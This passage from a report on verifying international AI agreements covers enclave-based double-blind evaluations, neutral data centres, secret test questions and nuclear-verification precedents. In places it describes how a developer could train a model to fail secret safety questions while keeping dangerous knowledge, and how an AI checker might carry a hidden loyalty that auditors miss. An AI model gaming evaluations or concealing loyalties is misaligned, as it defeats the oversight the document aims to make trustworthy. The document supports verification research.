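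The pilot showed that two organisations could write a test together, approve it and receive a result through an enclave, but it used stand-ins for the secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which anyone can download, instead of a confidential model, and five rows from a set of biology questions replaced the institute's confidential data. The evaluator could see the model's whole design, which a developer would normally want to hide. The pilot also did not test whether a determined attacker could break in. Its organisers listed larger clusters as a problem for later research, partly because the timing of messages between chips might leak information.

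OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot missed the central goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. That result is too weak to support Harack's claim in *AI Verification* (2026) that the approach "could be applied at scale today".

A second demonstration in 2026 came much closer. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, into an enclave on its own cloud service. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, tested it with safety questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. In AVERI's test, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. It took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. Neither party published a safety score,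 so the public learned that the method worked but not how safe the model was.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues is more guarded about how far an outsider could confirm this:

- Some of Google's code was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to approved functions, and it accepted the test on those terms.
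- Nobody outside Google could fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what the enclave was running.

AVERI was trying to keep its questions from Google, but it relied on Google's cloud, some Google code it had not seen and Google's word about the enclave. This was still safer than sending the questions in plain text, because Google would have had to subvert its own security product to read them. A sceptical government would want someone other than Google to run the cloud and verify the proof. It would also want a larger test, because this one used a single chip and the biggest models need many.

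### Why confidential computing may fail against a state

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them. A company and an evaluator can reasonably assume they won't, because both suppliers would lose customers if anyone found out. Rival states can't assume this so easily. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the chips used in both demonstrations, are all American. A Chinese verifier would have to believe that the US government hadn't obtained the companies' keys or ordered them to help.

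An American verifier would have the opposite worry about a data centre in China, where the operator has physical access to the chips. Harack and colleagues point out that the enclave features of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, are not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. The verifier would check the signature, find it valid and send its secret questions to the prover.

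Harack considers the technology probably adequate for commercial models but says it might be foolhardy to rely on it against the United States or China. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Cameras and seals around the machines would make physical attacks harder. The parties could also run two systems that depend on different makers' keys, so that a cheat would have to defeat both. But the same skilled agency would attack both, so if it defeated one, it would be more likely to defeat the other.

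### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues propose moving the most sensitive checks to a neutral data centre. The rivals would build, inspect and guard it together, preferably in a country allied to neither. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

The prover would do its work in its ordinary data centres and give the verifier hashes of that work, as in the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues. Later it would take the matching data, encrypted, to the neutral site, where the verifier's secret tests would run on it. Only the result would leave the site. The ordinary data centres would still need inspection, but not enclaves.

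A stricter version would give the prover a reason to cooperate. The prover's machines would lock each newly trained model with two keys, one from each side, so that neither side could use it until the checks were complete and the verifier released its key. A developer that had spent heavily on the model would want to resolve any doubts quickly, but the verifier could abuse this power by stalling.

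Intelligence services would have strong reasons to target the site, and Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data centre thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Cutting all the site's outside connections would help keep secrets in, but it would also stop the cameras and sensors that each side relies on from reporting to anyone outside. Each side might also insist on the right to destroy the site's memory in an emergency, and a prover that expected to fail could use that right to destroy the evidence. The agreement could discourage this by treating an unexplained wipe as grounds for suspicion. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar rule for companies that refuse access without a good reason.

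Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and list it among the projects that must start early. They add that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspections are quicker to arrange, but they expose more information to people.

### Who watches the watchers?

Even at a perfectly secure site, one side may need to keep its tests secret while the other needs to know what they contain. Suppose China wants to check that an American model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and brings 500 secret questions. If the developer saw them, it could train the model to fail those questions and leave its dangerous knowledge intact. Some of the questions might also contain dangerous knowledge themselves. But the United States needs to know that all 500 are about biology and that none is meant to reveal, say, military plans in the training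 data. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem.

One partial answer is to keep only the questions secret. Both sides would inspect the software that presents the questions, grades the answers and reports the result, and they would limit what it can report. British and Norwegian researchers used the same idea for nuclear warheads, with a device that turned a secret measurement into a yes or no.

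Such limits work well for large secrets but less well for small ones. If the software reported each of the 500 results as a yes or no, it would release at most 500 bits of information, far too little to reconstruct a model's weights. But 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so a few well-chosen questions could identify a military site. A single pass or fail for the whole test would release only one bit, but a developer that failed wouldn't know why and couldn't contest the result. Repeated tests would also gradually release more information.

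The evaluator may want to hide its grading code too. The approved list of functions can prevent this code from sending data out, but it can't show that the code measures knowledge of biology. Harack and colleagues suggest checking this with *meta-evaluations*, which are tests of whether a secret test does what its owner declares. For example, the two sides could run the Chinese test on one model known to have the dangerous knowledge and another known to lack it. A test that measures this knowledge should tell the two models apart, but so could one that also contains a few questions meant only for the real target. Harack and colleagues accept that meta-evaluations may never be perfect.

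The verifier could also let the prover pick some of the questions after the test and read them. The verifier would hand over hashes of all 500 beforehand, so it couldn't swap any of them later. If 20 were improper and the prover picked 50 at random, it would have about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one improper question. If only one were improper, the chance would be 10 per cent. The method would deter a verifier from spying with many questions much better than from spying with a single targeted one. The verifier would also have to replace the 50 revealed questions after every test.

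Finally, someone whom both sides trust could read the questions. An AI system would be attractive for this because the parties could erase its memory afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI could check complex properties without leaking secrets, if the technology develops favourably. But each side would first have to be confident that the system had no hidden loyalty to the other, a kind of fault that auditors often miss. None of these methods fully solves the problem, but together they would make it riskier to run a dishonest test and limit what someone could steal by doing so.

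### Reading rooms and mixed teams

People are useful when an automatic test gives an unclear result or nobody has written a suitable one. Harack and colleagues imagine assessors who examine selected material inside the neutral data centre and send out only a one-bit verdict. They doubt that people would add much to what software can do with huge objects such as training data. A person could make better sense of something short, such as a plan for how a model will be used.

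Assessors cannot be made to forget the secrets they see. Harack and colleagues therefore consider banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. They also describe a more extreme option, in which assessors would live for years at an isolated site, but concede that this would be unworkable in most situations. Even the employment ban would put off many candidates in such a small field.

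Companies already use less drastic methods. Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests on-site work, monitored laptops and the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. A controlled room protects the prover well, since the assessor can't carry documents away, but it protects the assessor much less. The prover can watch which files the assessor opens and learn what the assessor suspects and how it searches.

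Another method is to divide the material, so that one expert sees the training records and another sees the security logs. This prevents any one expert from leaking everything, but it also makes abstraction errors more likely because no expert sees all the material. A lead assessor could combine the experts' conclusions without seeing the secrets behind them.

In a mixed team with one expert from each rival and a majority from elsewhere, the rivals' experts could watch the procedure while the others read the sensitive material. Each rival would then know that the team had followed the agreed steps, but would have to rely on the outsiders' account of what the documents contained. Export controls may forbid a company to show certain technology to foreign nationals, even on its own premises, so the agreement would need an exemption for named inspectors.

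### When a security clearance costs an expert neutrality

A security clearance is a government's permission to see its secrets, granted after a background investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* says an AAL-4 audit may need both cleared staff and representatives of several countries. These requirements can conflict. The US government, for example, normally clears only American citizens, and close ties to foreigners can count against an applicant. An expert who has spent years earning the trust of Chinese colleagues may therefore have more trouble getting an American clearance.

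The clearance also makes its holder dependent on the government that granted it. That government can withdraw the clearance, which may end the holder's career in that field. It can prosecute holders who reveal secrets, and it may require some to submit their writing for review before publication. Even if an assessor with an American clearance were scrupulously honest, China would have good reason to discount their report that an American data centre was complying, because their access and freedom to publish would depend on the United States. China might still believe a report of a violation, since the assessor would be risking a great deal to make it.

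A security clearance does less harm to trust in an expert when it comes from the side that needs convincing. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British clearances searched the company's equipment for weaknesses. Those clearances gave the British government more reason to trust the staff. Huawei accepted the arrangement because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. A government would be far less willing to let people with a rival's clearance read its military secrets.

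Rivals could instead create a permission that covers one site and one task. Both would investigate each candidate beforehand, and neither could withdraw its approval during an inspection. The assessor would have to keep the prover's secrets but could disclose the finding. Either side could still reject candidates at the start, and might reject the most capable ones. In 2023 Iran legally withdrew its acceptance of several experienced International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. A fixed list of experts, agreed before any dispute, would make such refusals harder, as long as it had enough names to remain usable after a few vetoes.

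## How rival blocs have built shared expert groups before

Rivals can agree on a list of experts more easily when the people on it already know one another's work. Scientists from opposing states have formed joint expert groups several times, mostly to prepare for checks on nuclear weapons. One group started work 20 years before there was a treaty to verify, and others still have no treaty to verify.

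### Expert communities and national delegations

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term *epistemic community* for such groups. It means a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a credible claim to know what matters for policy in their field. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a policy goal. They may live in different countries and work for different governments.

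On a committee of national delegates, by contrast, each government appoints, instructs and can replace its own delegate. A delegate who privately thinks a measurement is sound may have orders to dispute it, whereas members of an epistemic community would accept it because they had agreed on the method. A group can be both if its members answer to their governments but judge evidence in the same way.

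In the same year, Emanuel Adler used Haas's idea to explain the origins of nuclear arms control. He traced them to a fairly small circle of American strategists and scientists who argued, around 1960, that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely. In his account, their ideas spread first through the US government and later to Soviet officials, partly through meetings between scientists, and helped to produce the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

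The shared policy goal is awkward for verification, given Kydd's argument about mediators who want to keep the peace. Assessors need common standards of evidence, but they are more believable if they don't all have the same politics.

### Twenty years of seismology

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Seismometers could record underground explosions, but scientists could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. Experts met occasionally in Geneva to discuss the problem. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after one such meeting in July 1973 that occasional meetings would lead nowhere. They wanted a lasting group with a mandate from governments.

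The international disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July 1976 to design a worldwide system of seismic stations, data links and data centres. The conference did not ask the group to negotiate a nuclear test ban or to judge whether anyone had broken one. Governments chose the members, and national institutions bore most of the cost. The Norwegian foreign ministry, for example, asked the seismic institute NORSAR to name Norway's experts. People from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session but had joined by August 1977.

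The group's first design, in 1978, called for two levels of data. Stations would routinely send short measurements, such as the arrival time and strength of each wave, and would send the full recording only when someone asked about a particular event. The group then tested its ideas in three worldwide trials. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, gives the details.

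| Test | Dates | Stations | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October to December 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | Short measurements, sent over the world's weather-data network | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| Second | April to June 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | Short measurements and full recordings | The same three and Canberra |
| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by the end, with 60 countries taking part | Continuous data from primary stations, and data on request from the others | Arlington only |

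Each test changed the design. The 1984 test exposed equipment problems and uneven standards, and the 1991 test convinced the group that the final system should have one data centre instead of four. Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, so countries could practise together without revealing anything about their weapons.

Each country paid for its own part in the third test. The United States contributed the most, including the data centre in Virginia, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. A rival might have hesitated to rely on a centre in the United States, but scientists from other countries also worked there, and it sent its data and results to institutions around the world. The United States later gave the centre's software to the test-ban organisation in Vienna.

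Governments used the group's work when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, which the UN General Assembly adopted by 158 votes to 3. Ringdal (1996) judged that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies, largely because of the GSE. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout its existence and so had reason to view its work favorably, but the treaty's seismic network later detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, which supports his claim.

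The treaty also has the organisation in Vienna supply the data but leaves each member state to decide for itself whether someone has cheated, so rivals only have to trust the same measurements. This suits states with their own seismologists. Other states have to build or borrow that expertise, and NORSAR has helped several countries in Central Asia to do so.

### Three stations in Kazakhstan

In July 1985 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda that nobody could verify. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposed that scientists place seismometers near both countries' test sites. NRDC is an American environmental group that opposed nuclear testing, as the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for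 Soviets* reported at the time.

NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, a state body, on 28 May 1986. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, recounts that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The money came from foundations and other private donors. Seismologists from American universities worked in pairs with colleagues from the Academy. They opened their first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing, and had three by the end of August. Each was about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan.

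The project depended on people who took risks inside their own systems. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran recalls that Evgeny Velikhov, who signed for the Academy, never got all the permissions he needed. The team brought 20 tons of equipment to Moscow, then learned that it couldn't go to the test site. The two sides then signed a memorandum stating that the project didn't need to record nuclear tests, and the Soviet authorities let the team set up its instruments about 180 kilometres from the site.

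When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station before every test to have the instruments shut down and sealed. Restarting them took so long that the stations were off for about half of the next two months. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the project was meant to show that seismometers could detect secret tests, and each shutdown gave advance notice of a declared one. That defence is fair for a demonstration, but a real monitoring system would need strict limits on shutdowns, because a state could otherwise carry out a secret test during one.

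The American government also obstructed the project. It told the Soviet seismologists that they could visit the planned stations in Nevada only if they first attended an American nuclear test and a demonstration of a measuring method the administration favoured. The Soviet government rejected this condition, so the seismologists could stay for only seven days and had to choose the station sites from maps, slides and rock samples. For a time, American scientists could do this research more freely in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists could in the United States.

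The project also bore on American officials' claim at the time that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set on underground tests. But rock under the Nevada site absorbs more of an explosion's energy than rock in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looks bigger from far away than an American test of the same size. Early data from the three stations suggested that the Soviet Union was complying with the limit.

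In 1988 the American and Soviet governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The two explosions had similar yields, yet a Norwegian station gave the American one a magnitude of 5.1 and the Soviet one 6.9. Each whole step on that scale means a wave ten times as large. NORSAR's scientists then estimated the Soviet yield from another type of wave, which gave more reliable results, and found it consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues report that the controversy over yields ended after this. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also credits the experiment with helping progress on arms control.

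The private project's contribution to the official one is harder to judge. Cochran's interviewer, a former US official, called the official experiment an outgrowth of the private project, but Washington had already been pressing for its own on-site measurements. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian retrospective by Amramina and Pilipenko, concludes that private organisations can sometimes achieve what politicians cannot. The clearest official endorsement came when the US Air Force took over the funding.

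The contacts had unplanned results. NRDC and other American scientists later held workshops with Soviet colleagues. At one in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff met Viktor Mikhailov, a senior figure in the Soviet weapons programme. Their contact helped lead to a deal under which Russia turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations.

### A country without warheads helps to inspect one

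To confirm that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead, inspectors must know that the object was a real warhead, but warhead designs are secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an obstacle, because it forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire such weapons. Yet many states without nuclear weapons don't want to leave inspections to the nuclear powers alone.

At a treaty conference in 2005, Britain offered to study the problem with other countries, and it began research with Norway in 2007, according to a UK government timeline (2012). The two governments supplied most of the experts. The British side included staff of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, and the Norwegians came from four institutions, including NORSAR. VERTIC, a London non-profit, also took part. The UK government described the project as the first in this field to combine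 a nuclear-armed state, a state without nuclear weapons and an independent organisation.

Half of the work was on *managed access*, the rules for where inspectors may go and what their hosts may cover up. The other half was on the yes-or-no device, called an *information barrier*. Inspectors need to confirm that an object contains a substantial quantity of the right material without learning exact figures (Chambers, 2020, in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*). Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which reveal the proportions of two of its forms, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, and so whether it is suitable for weapons. A full reading could also reveal details of the weapon's design, so the barrier keeps the reading inside a sealed box, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a yes or no.

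Such a box raises the same fears of cheating and spying as a monitoring device in a data centre. The British and Norwegian engineers designed theirs together, so each side knew how it should work. A common design also lets inspectors choose one box at random to use and take the rest apart. If the hosts build ten boxes and rig one, the inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding the rigged one, provided they can recognise the fault. This works best for simple electronics and would be much less reassuring for a device built around a modern AI chip, which experts can't fully examine.

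Hoibraten (2011) notes that the partners began with a single warhead because they considered it the easiest case. In June 2009 they rehearsed an inspection at a mock dismantling plant in Norway. Norway played a nuclear-armed state and Britain played the inspector, and the exercise included the first field test of two prototype barriers, according to the UK government (2010). Reversing the roles let Norwegian experts experience a host's worries about its secrets without seeing a British warhead.

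The British and Norwegian governments reported their results to treaty conferences, and their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) set out further research. Sweden and the United States later joined them in a four-country partnership. But no disarmament treaty uses the barrier. The project's success suggests that outsiders can help design a check on secrets they aren't allowed to see. It is weaker evidence that enemies could do so together, because Britain and Norway are NATO allies. Russia has opposed giving states without nuclear weapons a role in such inspections, arguing that sensitive knowledge could spread.

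### A partnership that China and Russia left

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification tried to bring more of the nuclear powers into this kind of work. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, have run it since 2015. More than 25 countries have joined and send technical and policy experts. CBRNE Central (2020) reported that the partnership's December 2019 meeting in Ottawa drew 89 representatives of 24 countries and the European Union.

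The partners first divided the dismantling of a warhead into 14 steps so they could ask what inspectors would need to check at each one. They then held practical exercises. France and Germany led one called NuDiVe, in which inspectors had to establish that nobody had diverted nuclear material during a simulated dismantling. Experts held it in 2019 and again in 2022, according to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*. Belgium led a separate comparison of ways to detect nuclear material.

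China and Russia observed the partnership's first phase, from 2015 to 2017, but did not take part in the second, according to Hiroshima for Peace. American leadership may have discouraged them, though Russia's objection to involving states without nuclear weapons would probably have been a problem under any leader. The partnership has trained people in many countries and still brought more than 100 experts to Geneva for its tenth anniversary, but it has had nowhere to apply their skills. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and no treaty requires anyone to dismantle warheads under the partnership's methods.

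### What the groups had in common, and what governments ignored

In all four cases, experts measured or rehearsed something together before any agreement required it. They chose material that was safe to share, such as earthquake data or a mock warhead. In the seismic projects, scientists from both blocs worked from the same data, so they could disagree only about how to interpret an event.

Long service also mattered. The GSE had only two chairmen in 20 years, both Swedish, and one scientific secretary. Its members also met socially. Console recalls that Donald Springer, an American member, invited all the others to a reception at his hotel every session. Ringdal and colleagues say the trust that grew over those years made the third test largely uncontroversial. Friendship can make people reluctant to accuse each other, but this was less of a danger for the GSE because it never had to decide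 whether a state had cheated.

These features may seem more effective than they are, because people mostly remember the groups that achieved something. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on a network to monitor a test ban, but governments never built it. The British had proposed about 170 posts on land, which were expected to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

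In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. Richards and Zavales, in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, find that all the most important technical issues had come to light by 1963. Governments still took another 33 years to adopt a complete ban.

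The GSE's history also suggests that political change helped the experts more than the experts influenced politics. Before Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Soviet delegation moved cautiously, and for years its scientists did not attend workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador proposed a wider exchange of full recordings, and by May 1987 Soviet experts were touring NORSAR. The experts could use this opening because their group already existed. When negotiations on the ban began in 1994, diplomats had a tested design to work from and finished in less than three years.

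Even a successful design does not oblige a government to accept the treaty. The US Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999, while the United States was still paying for the experimental data centre in Virginia. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries and has not entered into force. Its organisation still runs the monitoring network and practises inspections. CTBTO (2025) announced a six-week exercise in Namibia for October and November 2026, the third on that scale.

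Other groups' work never led to a treaty. From 1996 to 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed methods, including information barriers, that would let the agency check material from dismantled weapons. The governments never put the system into use. Such work can't make governments want an agreement, but it can still be worth funding, because nobody knows when they will want one, and they can adopt a method quickly if it already exists.

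A verification system doesn't have to be complete at first. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The strongest system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure, although there have been few known attempts at serious cheating. Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments could extend when they have the will.

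### Which of these conditions AI shares

AI experts have plenty of harmless material to practise on. They could use models that anyone can download and chips that anyone can buy, as seismologists used earthquakes. Large training runs also leave physical traces, because they need many chips, a lot of power and a building to hold them. Researchers from the rival countries are already writing together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues draw on past cooperation and consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

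Seismologists had an advantage that AI experts lack, because seismic waves cross borders without anyone's permission. Soviet officials knew that NORSAR could measure their explosions from 4,000 kilometres away, so they had less to lose by sharing data. AI assessors depend much more on the prover's consent, because a satellite can show that a data centre exists but not which model is running inside.

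*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also points out that nuclear weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, whereas no method of examining an AI model gives evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious problem for claims about how a model will behave, but much less so for claims about chips or records, since two rivals who compute the hash of the same file will get the same answer. A joint group would therefore do well to start with chips and records.

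Fujimoto and Benz also note that private companies lead AI development, while governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A foreign ministry could simply ask a research institute to send a seismologist. To form an AI group with real access, governments would also have to persuade companies to release scarce staff, and those companies would worry about what their rivals might learn.

An official mandate may also be slow to come. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI safety, but Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that past efforts have turned into airings of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues. The GSE shows that giving experts a narrow task and letting them run it themselves for years can protect technical work from such quarrels.

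The greatest difference is time. More than eight years passed between the founding of the GSE and its first worldwide test. An AI group starting now on that schedule would hold its first test in early 2035, and its treaty would follow in about 2047. The Center for American Progress says time is the scarcest resource for keeping AI under control. Seismologists also had a stable subject, since an explosion in 1996 shook the ground the same way as one in 1976. AI experts may find that a method they tested last year no longer works on current models.

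AI experts would avoid some of the delays that slowed the GSE. In the 1970s, GSE members exchanged data by telex and couldn't routinely share full recordings until computers and communications improved. AI experts can send each other models and test results in hours. Building personal trust and getting government approval are harder to speed up. Daley recommends short cycles of joint testing that experts can revise as the technology changes, starting if necessary with unofficial exercises or parallel national ones.

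The Kazakhstan project shows how fast an unofficial group can move when governments tolerate it. The American team got its export licence in little more than a week. A similar project today might put one monitoring device on a small cluster of chips in the United States and another in China, and let joint teams try to defeat the devices. The project would need visas and, if the chips were advanced American ones, an exception to the US export controls meant to keep such chips out of China.

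## Where an international expert base for AI could come from

A joint exercise on two small clusters of chips might need a dozen people, but an agreement between the United States and China would need hundreds, from many countries and available for years. Four existing groups bring together AI experts from different countries, though none was created to check one rival's claims on behalf of another.

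| Group | Who appoints | Who pays | American and Chinese experts | Tests models itself | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Each member government | Each member government | American only | Yes | Mostly public models in joint tests; some members see unreleased ones under separate deals |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The UN | Both | No | Published research |
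| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The British government | Both | No | Published research |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers invite people | A non-profit, the Safe AI Forum | Both | No | None |

Of the four groups, only the government institutes test models, and China doesn't belong to their network. Chinese experts take part in the other three, which discuss or summarise evidence produced by others.

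The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first guidance on good testing practice. In February 2025, China presented a separate body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several universities and laboratories.

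### When several teams test the same model

The network ran its first joint test in November 2024, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. The test covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented things that weren't in a text it was supposed to rely on. The institutes found that the results could be affected by small differences in method and by the techniques engineers use to run a model more cheaply. Because of those techniques, two teams may be testing slightly different versions of a model under the same name.

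In 2023, for example, engineers at Hugging Face compared several programs that run MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 per cent with one program and 48.8 per cent with another. The first program checked which answer letter the model produced, while the second compared how likely the model was to write out each full answer. A reader who saw only the two scores might have wrongly concluded that someone had cheated.

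Two honest teams can also get different results by chance. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers half the time, and each team tests it with its own random sample of 100 questions. Each team's score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 7. The scores will therefore differ by ten or more points roughly one time in six.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, institutes tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Both people and an AI system graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader's agreement with the people also varied.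 The institutes concluded that testers needed translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human graders, and more trials of the prompts that guide the AI grader.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on testing methods rather than the models' scores, because agents are especially hard to test consistently. An agent that completes a hacking task 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. One team could therefore correctly report that the agent usually fails, and another, allowing ten attempts, that it nearly always succeeds.

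Any such gap between rivals would lead to accusations. If an American laboratory reported 64 per cent and a Chinese one 49, each government could easily believe that the other had adjusted its figure. The teams could rule out most innocent causes by comparing hashes to confirm that they had the same model, fixing the settings in advance, and exchanging records of every question and answer. They could then rerun the disputed items together. The network's exercises are good practice for this, but the countries taking part have little reason to suspect each other. The published summaries of the second and third exercises name nine participants, not including the United States.

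### Panels that read the research

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes a yearly summary of research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, but it must not tell governments which policies to adopt.

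The Assembly approved the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats objected that the UN had overstepped its role. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans and two Chinese. One of the Chinese members, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud business, so a limit on nationality doesn't by itself keep out people with a stake in a large AI company.

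The International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject, the risks of general-purpose AI. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and Britain pays for it and provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but the writers decide what the report says. China was among the countries that backed the second edition. The US government didn't back it, though American researchers worked on it.

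Both groups have experience in agreeing on what a body of evidence shows. But their members can't demand records from a company, and many of them, however good they are at judging published research, have never examined a chip or searched a model for a planted fault. The groups also overlap, so adding up their membership lists would overstate the number of people available. Bengio, for example, chairs the report, sits on the UN panel and helped to found the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

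### Scientists who meet without their governments

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University helped organize the first meeting, in England in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in 2024, the participants proposed limits that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for international funds to support independent research on safety and verification.

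Diplomats call such unofficial contacts between rivals *Track II* talks. Participants can explore ideas without committing their governments, and they can keep meeting when official relations are bad. But the organisers choose whom to invite, and people who accept tend to be worried about AI already. A government that doubts the danger might see the group as campaigners, even if their science is good.

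The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, also published the November 2026 paper by Shih, Song and colleagues. Its 12 authors include Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University in Washington. Shih and colleagues start by turning broad goals for governing AI into concrete claims that someone can check. They then discuss three approaches, which they regard as complementary:

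- *Oversight-based verification* relies on people and institutions, such as inspectors and auditors.
- *Proof-based verification* relies on technical evidence, such as a cryptographic record that an operator can't alter unnoticed.
- *Infrastructure-based verification* relies on the chips, cables and buildings where the computing takes place.

Combining the approaches makes sense because each can cover a weakness in another. A cryptographic proof may show that a record is unchanged, but an inspector still has to look for any computers that produced no record. The approaches also need different experts. Governments could start training people for the first now, while the other two depend on less mature equipment.

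The proposal most relevant to an expert base is research and development that both countries trust. Engineers who build a monitoring device together learn how it can fail, and each side gains people who can explain it to their own government. This happened when Britain and Norway designed a device for checking warheads. Shih and colleagues add that such work will need public authorities and people from industry as well as researchers. Their paper shows that Chinese and Western scholars can agree on an account of the problem, though it doesn't commit either government to anything.

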